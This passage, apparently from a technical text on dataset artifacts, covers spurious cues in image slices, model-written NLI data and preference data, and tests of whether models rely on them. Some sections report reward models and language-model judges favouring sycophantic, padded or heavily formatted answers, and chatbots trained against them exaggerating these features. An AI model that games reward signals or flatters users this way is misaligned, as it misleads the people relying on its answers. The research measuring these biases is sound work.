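Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this kind of mistake happens. They gave 15 computer science students groups of 20 images from COCO and asked them to describe where a model was failing. Some image groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. The students didn't know where each group came from.

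To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues searched for new images that matched it and ran the model on them. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical images of the same object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
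| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The results exclude 44 of the 180 descriptions because Johnson and colleagues found fewer than 15 matching images for each. These probably included many of the rarest attributes, so the study provides less evidence about unusual cues than about common ones.

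Descriptions that matched more of the images were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. This undermines a common way of evaluating slices, in which researchers judge whether the top images share a theme.

People also saw different themes in the same images. Three students described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, all three descriptions were different.

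A description is best treated as a hypothesis and tested on images that the tool did not select, including some that the model classified correctly, which is where the zebra example goes wrong. Several students wanted to see how the model did on more than the 20 images, and one wrote that retrieving other images from the dataset would have helped to check a description.

### Attributes that captions leave out

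A tool that describes slices in words can report only what its captioning model or list of phrases can express. *VISLIX* (2025) warns that automatic descriptions are often too general and miss subtler errors. Such descriptions can also be nonsense outside everyday photography. In Kim and colleagues' tests of Bias-to-Text, the captions included "broken nose" for chest X-rays and "city from the air" for satellite images.

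Models trained on specialist data can help. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino on simulated classifiers with known errors, using embeddings learned from X-rays and their written reports. On average, about 77% of the top ten images in a slice were correct, compared with 70% for the best embeddings learned from images alone. But radiologists report what they consider worth writing down, and a cue can be something that nobody would mention.

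*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from breast MRI. The scans came from machines with magnetic fields of 1.5 or 3 tesla, and the researchers say that people can't tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. They arranged the training and validation data so that every image with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla machine and every image without one came from a 3-tesla machine. Two standard networks reached 99% accuracy on the validation set but only 52% and 55% on test images without this pattern. When trained on ordinary data, they scored between 77% and 82% on the test images.

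Tools that start from errors would have had few to analyse, because the networks made almost none on the validation set. A person looking at the images wouldn't have seen the cue, and a captioning model would have been unlikely to name it. The dataset came with a table of more than 100 facts about each patient and scan, including the field strength. Counting how often each field strength occurred with each label would have exposed the pattern without analysing the images. The same check would have flagged ethnicity in another version of the data, where all the tumour images came from one ethnic group and all the other images from another, although there the networks' test accuracy fell only to 71% or 72%.

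## Model-written test items and preference data

Language models now write many of the test examples that crowdworkers used to write. Developers also train chatbots on people's choices between two answers to the same request, and models often write both answers. Word counts and significance tests work on both kinds of data, though the statistics for paired answers are slightly different.

### One writer instead of thousands

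Gardner and colleagues expect writers' biases to cancel only where the writers don't share them. In a dataset written by a single language model, the biases don't cancel, because every example reflects the same ones.

Suppose that each of SNLI's 2,500 or so workers had a different favorite phrase and used it in a tenth of their contradictions. Each phrase would appear in about seven of the 183,000 contradictions, too few to pass the corrected significance test even if the phrase never occurred with another label. If one model wrote all the contradictions and had one such phrase, the phrase would appear in about 18,000 of them. Its PMI would be the same as that of each worker's phrase, but a classifier could identify a tenth of the contradictions from that phrase alone.

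A model given the same instructions as crowdworkers can also reproduce the habits they share, and when it writes every item, no other writers' items dilute its own patterns.

### SNLI rewritten by language models

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had followed. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and PaLM 2 each wrote one hypothesis per label for a third of SNLI's training premises, which produced 133,629 training pairs per model. The researchers checked the labels of 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's. They agreed with only 77% of PaLM 2's labels and dropped that model.

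Next, they fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. Each row of the table represents a classifier trained on one dataset, and the columns show its accuracy on the evaluation pairs from all four datasets.

| Trained on | SNLI | Llama | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

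When training and evaluation data came from the same source, the classifier reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the model-written sets and 72% on SNLI. For all three models, the classifier matched the recorded labels at least as often as the researchers did, even though the researchers had read both sentences. It had evidently learned to recognise which label the model was writing for, whether or not the hypothesis fitted that label.

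A few words reveal the label of many examples. Proebsting and Poliak call a word a give-away if at least 80% of its occurrences are in examples with the same label. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Answering "contradiction" whenever "swimming" appears and guessing otherwise would be about 7 percentage points more accurate than guessing alone. In the matching part of SNLI, the most frequent give-away for contradiction is "sleeping", and the same rule using that word would gain about 0.7 points. In Mistral's data, "There" occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments.

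*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the study, also tested a simple classifier trained on only the ten most informative words of each dataset. The classifier scored above 60% on every model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

Some of the give-aways came from the prompt. Its example of a neutral hypothesis contains "someone" and "catch", and both became give-aways for neutral in Llama's data. SNLI's human workers similarly reused "animal" and "outdoors" from their instructions. Other give-aways seem to come from strategies that people also use, such as choosing a general word for entailment ("person", "activity") or inventing a purpose for neutral ("practicing", "trying").

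Using several models would not necessarily make the biases cancel out. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses scored 68% to 81% on the other two models' hypotheses, so the models have many cues in common. But all three received the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how much the overlap would shrink if the prompts varied.

The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%), which suggests that GPT-4 uses the human cues more consistently than people do. SNLI may have been in GPT-4's pretraining data, but on average GPT-4's hypotheses share only about a fifth of their words with the SNLI hypotheses for the same premise and label. The researchers also read thousands of examples and found that the models' hypotheses were not paraphrases. Both findings make copying unlikely, but GPT-4 could still have learned the workers' habits from the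 corpus.

Hiring people doesn't guarantee independent writers either. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on one summarisation task probably used a language model.

The study used models from 2023, and the researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered. The accuracies of 86% to 96% therefore describe unfiltered output, whereas most datasets built with language models go through some quality control, such as Wu and colleagues' z-filtering.

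Builders can run the same kind of check on other model-written benchmarks, including evaluations of safety or behaviour. If each question comes with two answers, they can train a classifier on the answers alone. If the classifier usually picks the "safe" answer without the question, a model's score may depend on how the answers are phrased.

### From single examples to pairs

In preference data, each example consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers use these examples to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score R. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

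P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, so any feature that raises the score is likely to become more common in the chatbot's answers.

In preference data, the label is which of two answers won, so a feature can predict the winner only if it differs between them. A word in the prompt is the same for both answers, so it can help predict the winner only in combination with a feature of the answers. For a numerical feature such as length, the simplest statistic is the proportion of pairs in which the longer answer wins, which would be 50% by chance.

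For a yes-or-no feature such as containing a list, pairs in which both answers or neither have it reveal nothing. If only the chosen answer has the feature in b pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in c pairs, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Suppose that 1,000 pairs include 190 in which only the winner has a list and 110 in which only the loser does. Then z is 80/√300, or 4.6, and the answer with the list wins 63% of these 300 pairs. The other 700 pairs don't affect the result, so a large dataset can still provide little evidence about a particular feature.

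### Length

Length is the best-known cue in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured length in three datasets and trained a reward model on each. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers from StackExchange, and RLCD was generated by prompting a model for better and worse replies.

The correlation in the table is between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt. For the last two columns, the researchers removed pairs until the longer answer was equally likely to win or lose at every difference in length, then retrained the reward model.

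| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The cue is weakest in WebGPT, but the reward model trained on WebGPT has the strongest correlation with length. To see why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the gap between the two answers' scores for each training pair over several epochs, much as in a data map. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model was confident, it usually scored the longer answer higher, whether it was right or wrong. It may have relied on length because it could learn little else.

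Balancing removed the correlation in WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it in RLCD, perhaps because other properties of the preferred answers there correlate with length. It lowered accuracy in all three datasets, though some of that drop may come from having fewer training pairs.

Adding pairs worked better. In each added pair, the winner was an answer that had lost its original comparison, and the loser was an answer to a different prompt. This teaches the reward model that an answer has to fit its prompt. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy.

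They also used the original reward models to train chatbots. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The resulting chatbots beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Chatbots trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may be biased towards long answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model won only 48% of comparisons, even though it gave longer text than the formula did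 (141 tokens against 118).

### Lists, bold text and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked at formatting as well as length. In 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In data from the AlpacaEval benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but people did not.

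These correlations come from answers that also differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers took answers that had a certain pattern and removed only the pattern. For each pattern, they made 200 pairs of original and edited answers and had GPT-4 and six open models judge them. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

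| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so ArmoRM may have no preference for or against lists and emoji. It scores several qualities of an answer separately, which Zhang and colleagues think reduces its dependence on formatting. Other researchers retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, producing OffsetBias. Formatting was not one of those biases, and the preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%. Correcting a chosen set of cues can therefore leave others in place or strengthen them.

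A separate experiment tested how few examples are enough to create such a preference. The researchers started with about 72,000 comparisons and deleted every one that contained the pattern. They then added a small number of pairs in which the winner had the pattern and the loser was the same answer without it.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
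| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition is about 100 pairs. In ordinary data, 100 pairs would probably have less effect, because their answers would also differ in content and other pairs would show the opposite preference. Here the pattern was the only difference within each added pair, and the rest of the data had no counterexamples. McNemar's test would still detect the cue easily, since 100 wins and no losses give a z of 10.

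### Mining a preference benchmark for cues

Researchers knew to check for length and formatting because people had already noticed them. Other methods try to find such features automatically. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives readable principles from preference data, and people can then inspect those principles for biases. More recent examples are *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), on learning interpretable descriptions of preference data, and *From Weights to Words* (2026), on expressing in plain language what a preference model has learned.

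Ravuru and Srivastava applied their rules, which were proposed by a language model, to RewardBench 2, a six-part benchmark for reward models. They searched each part separately, with the same statistical filters as for MNLI.

| Part | Significant rules | Example | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | prompt about personal information, answer with a refusal phrase | chosen | 161 |
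| Safety | | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Focus | 163 | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | 3 | section headings | chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | 195 | much longer than the prompt | rejected | 2.00 |
| Precise IF | 0 of 95 | none | – | – |

The paper's main text reports the odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals, but its detailed table lists it for refusals of requests involving personal information. All the matching answers were chosen, so 161 probably reflects a correction such as adding 0.5 to each count. If so, and if about a quarter of the other answers were chosen, the figure is based on roughly 26 matching answers.

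This rule also probably doesn't describe an artifact. Declining to reveal someone's personal details is often the right response, so a good reward model should score the refusal higher. The apology is more likely to be an artifact, because a refusal can be just as safe without the word "sorry". A benchmark could separate the two by including harmless requests for which an apologetic refusal is the wrong answer.

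In Focus and Ties, longer answers tend to be rejected. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the Ties result as a rediscovery of the correlation that Singhal and colleagues reported, but it has the opposite sign. The published figures imply that 84% of answers much longer than their prompt were rejected in Ties, compared with about 72% of the others. The gap was much wider in Focus, where 82% of answers over 300 words were rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter ones. These parts would usefully penalise a reward model that favours long answers, but they would also give credit to one that simply favours short answers.

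Another rule in Ties links the chosen answers to the names of the houses in *Harry Potter* (odds ratio 3.6). Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise in the annotation of one topic. A simpler explanation may be that a question asked for a house and those names were correct. One question with many answers could produce this pattern, which could appear in the held-out data too if answers to that question fell on both sides of the split.

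No rule was significant in Precise IF. The researchers note that this part may have no surface cues, or may have cues that their rules can't express. They didn't run any reward model on RewardBench 2, so all these results describe only the benchmark.

### When people really prefer the longer answer

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate feature, because a longer answer can be more informative. Deciding whether length is an artifact is harder here than in SNLI, where the right label follows from the meaning of two sentences. In preference data, the label is whatever people chose, so if they like long answers, a reward model that favours long answers predicts their choices correctly. As with "amazing" in film reviews, whether the feature counts as an artifact depends on the purpose. Length is reasonable evidence of which answer people will pick, but a poor way to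 judge whether an answer is correct.

Edited answers can show whether people like a feature itself or something that usually comes with it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used them to test length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared the two rewritten versions so both had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

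People largely shared the models' preference for list structure. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority in more than half of pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

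A disagreement rate near 50% can mean that people don't care about a feature, rather than that they dislike it. If people were indifferent to jargon, for example, their majority vote would be close to a coin toss, and any reward model would disagree with it about half the time. It is more informative to compare how often people and models choose the exaggerated version, as in the figures for sycophancy.

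The researchers also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The second figure could easily be due to chance. A skew that small would need about 700 pairs with jargon in only one answer to be significant at the 1% level, even in a single test, and many of the 2,500 pairs would have had jargon in both answers or neither.

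Across the five features, the average correlation with the choice between edited answers was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People choose longer answers in ordinary data, which is consistent with the negative figure because the edits added redundant phrases, whereas a naturally longer answer often contains more information. People can dislike padding and still prefer detail, but a reward model that has learned only to count words can't distinguish padding from detail.

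Training a chatbot on preference data can exaggerate a format even when people really do prefer it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this tends to happen because changing an answer's format is much easier than improving its content. They further trained a version of Llama 3 that already used bold text and lists heavily, and it used them even more, including when the preferences came from the reward model whose training data had no examples of either pattern. Training can exaggerate length in the same way, and people who prefer 192-word answers to 160-word ones may not want 400 words.

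## Whether a detected correlation predicts what a model uses

A scan of a dataset finds features that a model could use to predict the label. To find out whether a trained model uses one of them, researchers have to experiment on the model. They can give it only the feature, check its errors on examples where the feature points to the wrong label, edit the feature out, or plant a cue in the data before training. These tests sometimes disagree, and the features most strongly correlated with the label are not always the ones that most affect the model's predictions.

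### One word at a time

To test whether words with high z-statistics affect a model's predictions, Gardner and colleagues ran the model on single words. They assigned each word that occurs at least 20 times in the dataset to the label for which its z-statistic was highest. For each label, they selected the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. They ran the model twice on each selected word, once with the word as the entire premise and an empty hypothesis, and once the other way round. They averaged the two probabilities for the word's label to estimate how far the word alone pushes the model towards that label.

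ALBERT, a small pretrained model, was fine-tuned on SNLI and assigned entailment an average probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The gap was 7.9 points for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an older inference dataset, the gap for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the gap is smaller because RTE has about a hundredth as much training data, though the two models also differ.

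The high-z words include common ones with modest skews, such as "for", "to" and "there", so the result suggests that models learn weak correlations as well as extreme ones like that of "nobody". But a few words could account for much of each gap. If ten of the 50 contradiction words each raised the probability by 62.5 points and the other 40 had no effect, the average increase would still be 12.5 points.

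One-word inputs are also very different from the sentence pairs the models trained on. A model might lean towards contradiction when given only "sleeping" but ignore the word when given two full sentences. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose single words because swapping high-z words for low-z ones in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense.

### Examples that go against the cue

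Tests on real examples avoid this problem. Serrano and colleagues' permutation test compares a model's accuracy on examples where a word has its usual label with its accuracy on examples where it doesn't. Ravuru and Srivastava used a variant restricted to examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. For negation, they took the MNLI pairs that have a negation word but are not contradictions, and calculated how often the model wrongly predicted contradiction. They checked whether this rate was significantly higher than the rate for pairs without a negation word.

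All ten of Ravuru and Srivastava's MNLI rules passed this test, for both BERT and RoBERTa. They treat the test only as a screening step, because something else about those pairs could cause the errors. For example, when a pair has high word overlap but no entailment, the label often depends on one small difference between the sentences, which makes the pair hard even for a model that ignores overlap.

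### Editing the feature out

Changing the feature and nothing else would rule out such explanations. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to get close to this with a language model:

1. Take training examples that match a rule and have the label that goes with it.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite each example so that it no longer matches the rule but keeps its label.
3. Run the rule's code to confirm that the feature is gone, and have Qwen3-32B label the new pair without knowing the intended label. If either check fails, try again.
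4. Compare the trained model's probability for the label before and after the edit.

They counted a rule as used if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and the fall was significant at the 1% level. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six, and each model used the same rules in all three training runs. The table lists seven of the rules. The p-values come from one run of each model.

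| Rule | Odds ratio | BERT's average shift (points) | Edited examples | p, BERT | p, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | 3.5 | −15.0 | 106 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | 3.3 | −11.1 | 93 | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| Negation word in hypothesis | 2.9 | −7.9 | 421 | 0.00000002 | 0.00003 |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | 5.4 | −6.8 | 78 | 0.003 | 0.91 |
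| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | 3.4 | −6.7 | 75 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Absolute terms in both sentences, negative in only one | 8.1 | −10.1 | 47 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | 10.0 | −7.4 | 27 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The last rule, which has the highest odds ratio, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is probably right, but this rule is weak evidence for it. BERT's average shift was larger for this rule than for two of the rules that passed. The effect was 0.32 standard deviations relative to the variation between examples, compared with 0.28 for negation, which passed easily because it had 421 examples. The test would need about 120 examples to have an 80% chance of detecting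 an effect of 0.32 at the 1% level, but this rule had 27.

The differences between BERT and RoBERTa vary in strength too. RoBERTa's average shift was below 3 points for each of the three rules that only BERT used. RoBERTa showed no sign of using the rule with a p-value of 0.91. The other two results are consistent with a small effect.

In a rough check using the published figures for the ten rules, the size of BERT's shift has a rank correlation of −0.30 with the odds ratio and 0.72 with coverage (the share of the label's examples that match the rule). Ten rules are too few to settle which statistic best predicts reliance, especially since three of them measure word overlap. But a model would plausibly gain more from a moderate cue in many examples than from an extreme cue in very few. If so, scores that take frequency into account, such as the z-statistic and local mutual information, would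 be better for predicting what a model will use.

### What else an edit changes

Many MNLI pairs match several rules at once, and GPT-4o's edits were meant to remove all of them together. In one original pair, the premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the form of a pagoda, and the hypothesis is that neither may, because no one knows this construction style. In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". This edit removed four of the ten rules, so any fall in the probability of contradiction counts towards all four. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each shift as an upper bound on the contribution of a single feature.

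An edit can also make a model's reliance on a cue look smaller than it is. In the same example, the new hypothesis still contains a negation, because "cannot" is not on the rule's list of words. If BERT treats "cannot" much like "not", the edit has not removed the cue.

Memorisation is another possible problem, because the edited examples came from the training data and BERT had already learned the right labels for the original wording. Any rewrite might lower its confidence, regardless of the feature removed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* avoided a similar problem by comparing two rewritten versions of each answer. The near-zero result for RoBERTa on one rule suggests that rewriting alone doesn't have a large effect, at least for that model.

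HANS also shows a difference between BERT and RoBERTa in reliance on word overlap that the edit test's yes-or-no result mostly hides. In the edit test, both models "used" all three overlap rules, with similar p-values. But on the non-entailed HANS pairs where the hypothesis only rearranges words from the premise, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. On those where the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, BERT was right 1.4% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%.

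The two tests also give different results on which corrections work. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on balanced groups, the average shift shrank by 62%, but BERT did no better on HANS. Product of experts shrank the shift by 52%, with large differences between runs, and raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. One possible reason is that a model can become less confident in general, so its probabilities move less after every edit even if it still ranks the labels by the same cues.

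### Sentiment words and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the edit test on BERT models trained on IMDb and on SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and detected no reliance on sentiment words. The rules had average odds ratios of about 5. Eight of the IMDb rules and five of the SST-2 rules had enough examples to test, and none had a significant effect. The average shifts were 0.67 points for IMDb and 0.26 for SST-2. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since sentiment words are how a review expresses its label.

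However, a model that used only sentiment words could produce the same result. Suppose the model adds up a score for each word, with 2 points for "superb", 2 for "moving" and −1 for "slow". GPT-4o has to remove "superb" and keep the review favourable, so it might write "a triumph" instead. If that phrase is also worth 2 points, the total doesn't change. The test works for negation in MNLI because a sentence can contradict another without a negation word, but it is much harder to praise a film without any words of praise.

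Another result in the same study supports this explanation. When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase the directions linked to the eight IMDb rules from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They regard this as a coarser intervention that erased sentiment in general, which seems plausible. But if erasing these words also erases sentiment, the model must represent the two in much the same way.

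The results for CivilComments also cast doubt on the claim that models do not rely on words that express the label. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" express toxicity about as directly as "superb" expresses praise. When GPT-4o removed such insults from toxic comments but kept the comments toxic, BERT's predicted probability of toxicity fell by 66.8 points, the largest shift of any rule. The shifts were 43.0 points for religious terms and 49.4 for terms about sexual orientation. Some of these edits removed several features at once, but nine of the ten rules also passed a stricter test in which GPT-4o removed only one feature.

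The 13 null results therefore show only that BERT didn't depend on those words when the rest of the review expressed the same opinion.

### How easily a model can extract a feature

A model's reliance on a feature depends partly on how easily the model can detect it, which even a perfect measurement of the correlation would not capture. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023), Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that two quantities predict whether a fine-tuned language model will use a feature. These are the feature's extractability in the pretrained model and the evidence against the feature, meaning the share of training examples in which it appears without the feature that determines the answer.

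Researchers measure extractability as a minimum description length (MDL). They train a simple classifier to detect the feature from the pretrained model's representation, then calculate how many bits it would take to transmit the classifier and the correct answers to someone who already has the inputs. If half of 1,000 texts have the feature, listing the answers without a classifier takes 1,000 bits. A classifier that quickly learns to find the feature might reduce this to 100, while one that learns slowly might save very little. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to extract. The measurement needs only the pretrained model, so a builder can make it before fine-tuning.

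Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same two quantities matter in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own output rather than from labels. They had GPT-2 continue film reviews and rewarded it for writing positive text if the prompt had a target feature, and negative text otherwise. In one task, the target was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the cue was the word "review" before the rating.

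A proportion p of the training prompts had the cue without the target. The rest were divided equally between prompts with both and prompts with neither, so the chance that a prompt with the cue also had the target was

p(target | cue) = ((1 − p)/2) / ((1 − p)/2 + p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

When p was 0, the cue and the target always occurred together, so there was no evidence against the cue. Whether GPT-2 learned the target then depended on how easy the target was to extract relative to the cue. For the easiest targets, GPT-2 still received high rewards on prompts that had only the cue. Harder targets needed more evidence against the cue.

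| Task | Evidence needed (p) | Chance of the target, given the cue |
|---|---|---|
| "Film" or "movie" | 1% | 98% |
| Rating above 6 | 5% | 90% |
| Number of spaces | 50% | 33% |

A cue that occurred with the target 98% of the time misled GPT-2 in the rating task but not in the "film" or "movie" task, although a scan of the data would have given the cue the same score in both.

The last row probably overstates what GPT-2 learned. With that much evidence against the cue, its reward fell sharply on prompts that had both the cue and the target. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write negative text every time, which is correct for prompts with only the cue. Results were also mixed for prompts with only the target, a combination that never appeared in training. The researchers discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed on prompts with neither feature, because training hadn't produced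 a good policy. GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards, and each experiment had only one cue.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separately varied two influences on which features a model uses, predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) and availability (how easily a model can extract it). Statistics like PMI and z depend on predictivity but not on availability.

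Each example in their artificial dataset has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers. One is the shortcut, z_s, and the other is the core feature, z_c. Both come from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of yμ_s and yμ_c, so they tend to be positive when y is positive and negative when it is negative. The predictivity of a feature is the chance that its sign matches the label:

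predictivity = Φ(μ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.6.

The network doesn't receive z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s is like repeating the shortcut many times or widening its range. It makes the shortcut more available without changing how often its sign matches the label. (In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues made a feature harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network.)

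After training, they ran the network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculated

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here n is 900, and ŷ is 1 if the network predicts the positive label and 0 otherwise. Reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. Subtracting the optimal classifier's score matters because that classifier may also make some use of the shortcut.

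Hermann and colleagues found that networks preferred the more available of two features when both had a predictivity of 90%. They also found a bias towards the shortcut feature when its predictivity was only 85% and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. They conclude that availability can override predictivity.

A network with a positive bias may still use the core feature more than the shortcut. In the second case, the formulas imply that the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and has a reliance of about −0.67. The paper illustrates one network with a bias of 0.53. If that network came from this setting, its reliance was about −0.14, so it used the shortcut far more than the data justified, but still slightly less than the core feature.

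The bias also depended on the architecture. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had relatively little bias. Adding a hidden layer with a nonlinear function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), increased the bias, and so did adding more layers.

Hermann and colleagues also derived this contrast mathematically for very wide two-layer networks. They calculated how much the network's predictions would change if one feature became slightly more amplified. In a linear network, the two features have equal influence by this measure, whatever their amplification. In a ReLU network, the feature with the larger value of α × μ has more influence. For features with predictivities of 85% and 90%, the less predictive one would have more influence once its amplification was 1.24 times that of the other.

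This threshold is much lower than the 64-fold amplification in the experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference in influence first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure. The derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained an image network on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 99% and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on these images. These changes don't affect how often each background appears with each bird, so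 a count of labels and backgrounds would have been the same before and after.

A difference in availability would also explain why Nam and colleagues' networks relied on colour to name digits but not on digits to name colours. To predict from a dataset which features a model will rely on, a builder would need to estimate each feature's availability to that model as well as its correlation with the label.

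### Models that never trained on the dataset

A model picks up some of the peculiar associations in the dataset it trains on. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) uses these associations to identify which datasets a text classifier was trained on. For each keyword in a list, it measures how similar the classifier's internal representation of the keyword is to the classifier's weights for each label. It then subtracts the lowest of these similarities from each of them. If a keyword's similarities to three labels are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, its scores are 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The scores for all the keywords and labels form a map.

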